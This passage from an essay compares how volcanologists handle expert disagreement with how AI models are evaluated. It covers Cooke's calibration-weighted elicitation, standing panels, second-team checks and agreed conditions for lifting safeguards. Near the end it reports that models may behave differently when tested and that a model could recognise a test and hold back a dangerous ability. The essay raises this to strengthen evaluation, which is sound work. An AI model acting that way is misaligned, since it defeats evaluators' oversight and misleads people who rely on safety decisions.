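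The reassurance went against the IAVCEI guideline that nobody should intentionally understate a hazard. But the case also shows that the quality of a single message depends on the discussion behind it. One of the experts, Giulio Selvaggi, later said he had shown a map on 31 March that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. A spokesperson could have told residents that the swarm was not a reliable warning sign, but that they lived in one of the most dangerous places in Italy and had good reason to sleep elsewhere if their building was weak. According to Giordano (2015), *Document by the IAVCEI Task Group on Crisis Protocols*, IAVCEI broadened its guidelines in view of L'Aquila.

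AI evaluators could use written rules about sharing data and reporting dissent, but two of the volcanologists' rules would do harm if evaluators copied them directly. One is that outsiders should stay away unless the host welcomes them, which would let a developer exclude any evaluator it disliked. That rule is more reasonable for volcanoes, because the local observatory doesn't own the volcano or profit from it.

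The rule about speaking with one voice suits a situation where people may have to leave home within hours. Most decisions about releasing a model can wait while people compare two conflicting reports. Evaluators therefore have less reason to hide their differences, and METR's practice of letting a researcher publish a separate estimate suits them better. The one-voice rule might still suit an emergency in which a released model was already helping attackers and users needed clear instructions.

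### Giving more weight to better-calibrated experts

Structured expert elicitation replaces a general argument with separate probability estimates. Newhall and colleagues recommend asking each scientist for the probability of every branch of a logic tree, such as whether magma is rising and, if so, whether it will reach the surface. The scientists discuss their reasons, and they all agree in advance to support the combined result.

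The organisers could simply average the answers, but then somebody who is always too confident has as much influence as anyone else. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers:

1. The organisers write about ten calibration questions. They know the answers, but the experts do not. One might be how many days passed between the first steam explosion and the magmatic eruption at Pinatubo in 1991.
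2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one, with a 5% chance that the truth is below it; a middle one, with an even chance either way; and a high one, with a 5% chance that the truth is above it. For Pinatubo, an expert might say 20, 60 and 200 days. The answer, 67, falls between the middle and high numbers.
3. The three numbers create four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
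4. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, someone could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

To find the calibration score for N questions, the organisers calculate

D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p),

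where s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four bands. They then look up how often a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D.

Suppose three volcanologists answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the probability of a magmatic eruption. The information scores here are invented, and the minimum calibration score is 0.05.

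| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability of eruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.90 |

For expert A,

D = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111) ≈ 1.5,

and a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that high about 68% of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only one should have. C therefore gets no weight, and the combined probability is

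0.59 × 0.10 + 0.41 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16.

A simple average of the three estimates would have been 0.42, mostly because of C.

Ten questions are so few that B's weight would have risen from 0.41 to 0.65 if one of the two answers above B's range had fallen just inside it. The combined probability would have risen only to 0.20, because A and B do not disagree very much, but if they disagreed more, a single lucky answer could change it a lot.

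A more serious objection is that experts who do well on the calibration questions may not do well on the question that matters. Expert C could be careless about Pinatubo and still be the only one who understood this volcano. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke partly tested this on 33 earlier studies, by setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and checking them against the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. This is encouraging, but Cooke was testing his own method, and the check used calibration questions rather than the forecasts the studies were meant to produce.

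A procedure like this would have been useful on 14 August 1976, even without the weights. Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin would each have had to write down a probability before agreeing on a statement. If Tomblin still thought the chance of a large eruption was one in eight, the three would have found it hard to tell officials that the process was irreversible.

### Montserrat

The eruption on Montserrat began much as La Soufrière's had. *Rationalising a volcanic crisis through literature* (Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo, 2011) describes three years of increased earthquakes, then steam explosions from 18 July 1995. That autumn, scientists identified new magma. The authorities evacuated the capital, Plymouth, for the last time in 1996, and pyroclastic flows and mudflows later buried it. Two-thirds of the population left the island.

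Willy Aspinall, who had helped monitor La Soufrière in 1976, introduced Cooke's method on Montserrat in 1995. Newhall and colleagues called it an interesting trial and wrote that the government considered the results in its decisions. *Whose reality counts?* (Haynes, Barclay and Pidgeon, 2008) reports that a risk assessment panel was by then meeting twice a year.

Haynes and colleagues interviewed 31 scientists and officials and 35 members of the public, and surveyed another 173 people, mostly in 2003 and 2004. They found plenty of conflict, much of it between scientists and politicians. Some local ministers distrusted the scientists for being unable to reduce the uncertainty. The ministers wanted the British governor to ease restrictions, while the government in London wanted safety rules strictly followed. The governor sometimes departed from the scientists' advice. In meetings, officials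 repeatedly misunderstood the same points.

So elicitation could give officials a single estimate with its uncertainty, but it could not make them understand it, agree on how much risk to accept, or get people to act on it. In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. *More than a warning* notes that survivors had gone there to tend their farms or to escape unpleasant conditions in the shelters, among other reasons. Better shelters would probably have saved more lives than more accurate probabilities.

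It is hard to say how much the method improved the science on Montserrat, since nobody can rerun the crisis without it. But the scientists there had a regular way of recording their differences, which those in Guadeloupe lacked.

Researchers have started using elicitation for AI risk. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled forecasters, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but one had already done it by spring 2025.

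The institute reported medians and did not use Cooke's weights. But the troubleshooting forecast happened to serve as a calibration question, and most of the experts got it wrong by underestimating AI. Although that error does not show that they were also wrong about epidemics, it is a reason to treat the 1.5% as very uncertain.

In another study from 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked experts to use a model's results on a set of cybersecurity tasks to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. The study was only a pilot, but its aim was to connect test scores to harm.

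Cooke's method in one way suits AI evaluation much better than it suits volcanology. Evaluators run new tests all the time, so organisers could ask them to predict the results and collect a hundred calibration questions in a year. METR and Anthropic staff could have done this before estimating how much AI had sped up research. The old objection would still apply, since someone who predicts test scores well may be poor at predicting harm.

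### An outside panel

When experts can't agree, officials can ask scientists who were not involved to review the evidence. A committee that did this in 1976 helped end the evacuation but took more than five weeks to meet. A standing panel could respond faster because its members would already know the volcano.

A standing panel can also fail. The commission that met in L'Aquila was a standing panel and included some of Italy's leading earthquake scientists, but officials had called the meeting to calm the public. The two pages of minutes appeared in a magazine only after the earthquake. A panel is much more useful if it can choose its own questions and publish its conclusions immediately in its own words.

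The Italian government commissioned an international panel after the disaster, and its report was more careful. According to Alexander's summary, the panel found that the technician's radon measurements were not a valid prediction, but that the earthquake was unsurprising given the area's long-term hazard. It also recommended telling the public more about seismic risk and probabilistic forecasts. Residents had needed to hear both points before 6 April, because the area was dangerous even though the prediction was invalid.

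Independent panels are difficult to form in a small field, as the 1976 committee's links to both camps showed. Panels also depend on whoever collected the data, and officials can use a panel's approval to avoid responsibility for a decision.

AI evaluation has outside reviewers but no panel to which two parties could take a dispute. Developers choose their own embedded assessors, and the committee that hears Transluce's complaints belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. The International AI Safety Report draws on experts nominated by about thirty countries, but they summarise research and do not rule on individual models.

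A standing panel could be particularly useful when a developer has redacted the evidence. Its members could read the full version in confidence and tell the public whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusion. In METR's dispute with Anthropic, a panel would have given outsiders a second opinion while keeping the redacted details private. The developer should not be able to pick the members. The members would also need access before a dispute began, because the developer might already have a newer model if they took five weeks to meet.

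### Checking the decisive evidence again

When a disagreement depends heavily on one observation, another team can examine it with different instruments, as laboratories eventually did with the supposed fresh glass. The correction came weeks late, but this was the most clearly successful practice in 1976 because it removed an error that argument had not.

Officials can't always wait for a second opinion, but scientists can send a sample to a better laboratory the same day and tell officials that the finding is provisional. A check can also confirm that a danger has grown, as it did on Montserrat when scientists identified new magma.

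Newhall and colleagues also say that enthusiasts for a new method should be its toughest critics and treat it as an experiment until it has proved reliable, because enthusiasts sometimes fail to mention a method's limitations in the rush of a crisis. Most methods of evaluating AI are new enough for this rule to apply.

An AI model is easier to re-examine than volcanic ash, because a developer can give two teams the same version of the model and the full records of earlier tests. To avoid bias, the second team could grade answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the first team had concluded. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluators should agree on which test result would change the decision, and have two organisations run that test. If a release depends mainly on a single biology test, running it twice is little work compared with the harm a wrong decision could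 cause.

The main obstacle to using a second team is secrecy. Test records may contain commercial secrets, or instructions for making a weapon or attacking a computer system. That justifies choosing the team carefully and protecting the records, but not doing without the team.

### Agreeing in advance when to lift a precaution

Newhall and colleagues describe a common mistake: scientists keep an alert level high after the danger has probably passed. The scientists may want to be cautious, or may fear that changing their minds will damage their credibility. Newhall and colleagues advise lowering an alert as soon as the evidence warrants it, but not changing it with every small fluctuation.

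Agreeing on the conditions beforehand makes this easier. In August 1976 the scientists could have told the prefect that Basse-Terre should reopen after, say, three weeks without an earthquake above magnitude 3, provided that two laboratories had found no new magma in the ash. The figures would have been debatable, but in October people who had predicted a catastrophe could have followed the rule without having to say they had been wrong.

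A simple rule can also rely on the wrong measure. In September 2017 the government of Vanuatu decided to evacuate all 11,600 inhabitants of the island of Ambae, partly because scientists had raised the volcano's alert level to 4 out of 5. The eruption stayed at the summit, far from most villages, and people began returning within weeks. In July 2018 the alert level was lower, but falling ash severely damaged houses, crops and livestock, and the government evacuated the whole island again. The alert level described the volcano's activity but was a poor guide to whether people could live nearby. Conditions agreed in advance should therefore trigger a prompt review, and anyone who wants to depart from them should explain why in public.

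AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and they could set equally specific conditions for removing them. For example, a developer might restrict a model's help with virology until two outside teams had each spent 200 hours trying and failing to get certain kinds of dangerous assistance from it. If the developer changed the condition after seeing the results, it should publish the model's results under both the old and new conditions, so that readers can judge whether it improved the condition or changed it for convenience.

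The conditions should be stricter when a decision is hard to reverse. If La Soufrière had become more dangerous in December 1976, officials could have evacuated people again. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy.

### Where the comparison fails

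Unlike a volcano, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, as Apollo and OpenAI found. This makes repeated tests less useful than they seem.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 0.2 probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a team would miss the ability 40% of the time if it was there. Assume also that no team ever finds an ability that the model lacks. After one clean result, the probability is

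(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

If a second team's chance of missing the ability is independent of the first's, another clean result lowers the probability that the model has it to about 0.04. But if the first team missed it because the model recognised the test and held back, the second team will probably miss it for the same reason, and the probability stays close to 0.09. In that case, even many more tests of the same kind would hardly help, and evaluators would learn more from other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

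The people involved also have different powers and interests. The prefect decided whether to evacuate, but he did not own the volcano, and Tazieff could climb it and contradict the official advisers the same day. An AI developer often owns the model, controls who may examine it, decides whether to release it and profits if it does. The President's demand for zero risk pushed officials in Guadeloupe towards too much caution, whereas competition pushes developers towards too little. Volcanologists wrote their rules partly to protect local teams from disruptive outsiders, so the rules need changing before they can protect outside evaluators from a powerful developer.

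Finally, AI evaluators may never find out who was right. By the spring of 1977, people in Guadeloupe could see that no magmatic eruption had come, and the evacuation had no effect on whether one would. Safeguards on an AI model do affect the outcome, so if a developer restricts a model and nobody misuses it, the model may have been harmless or the restrictions may have worked. If a developer releases a model after a reassuring evaluation, someone with better tools may find a dangerous use for it a year later, so there is no obvious date on which the evaluators can say they were right.

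They can partly get round this by making narrower, dated forecasts. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model could help an amateur attack a power company could each give a probability that a particular outside team will use the model to break into a simulated network within a month. One result would settle little, but over several dozen such forecasts, people could see whose probabilities were more accurate and give that person's judgement more weight on the questions that nobody can test.
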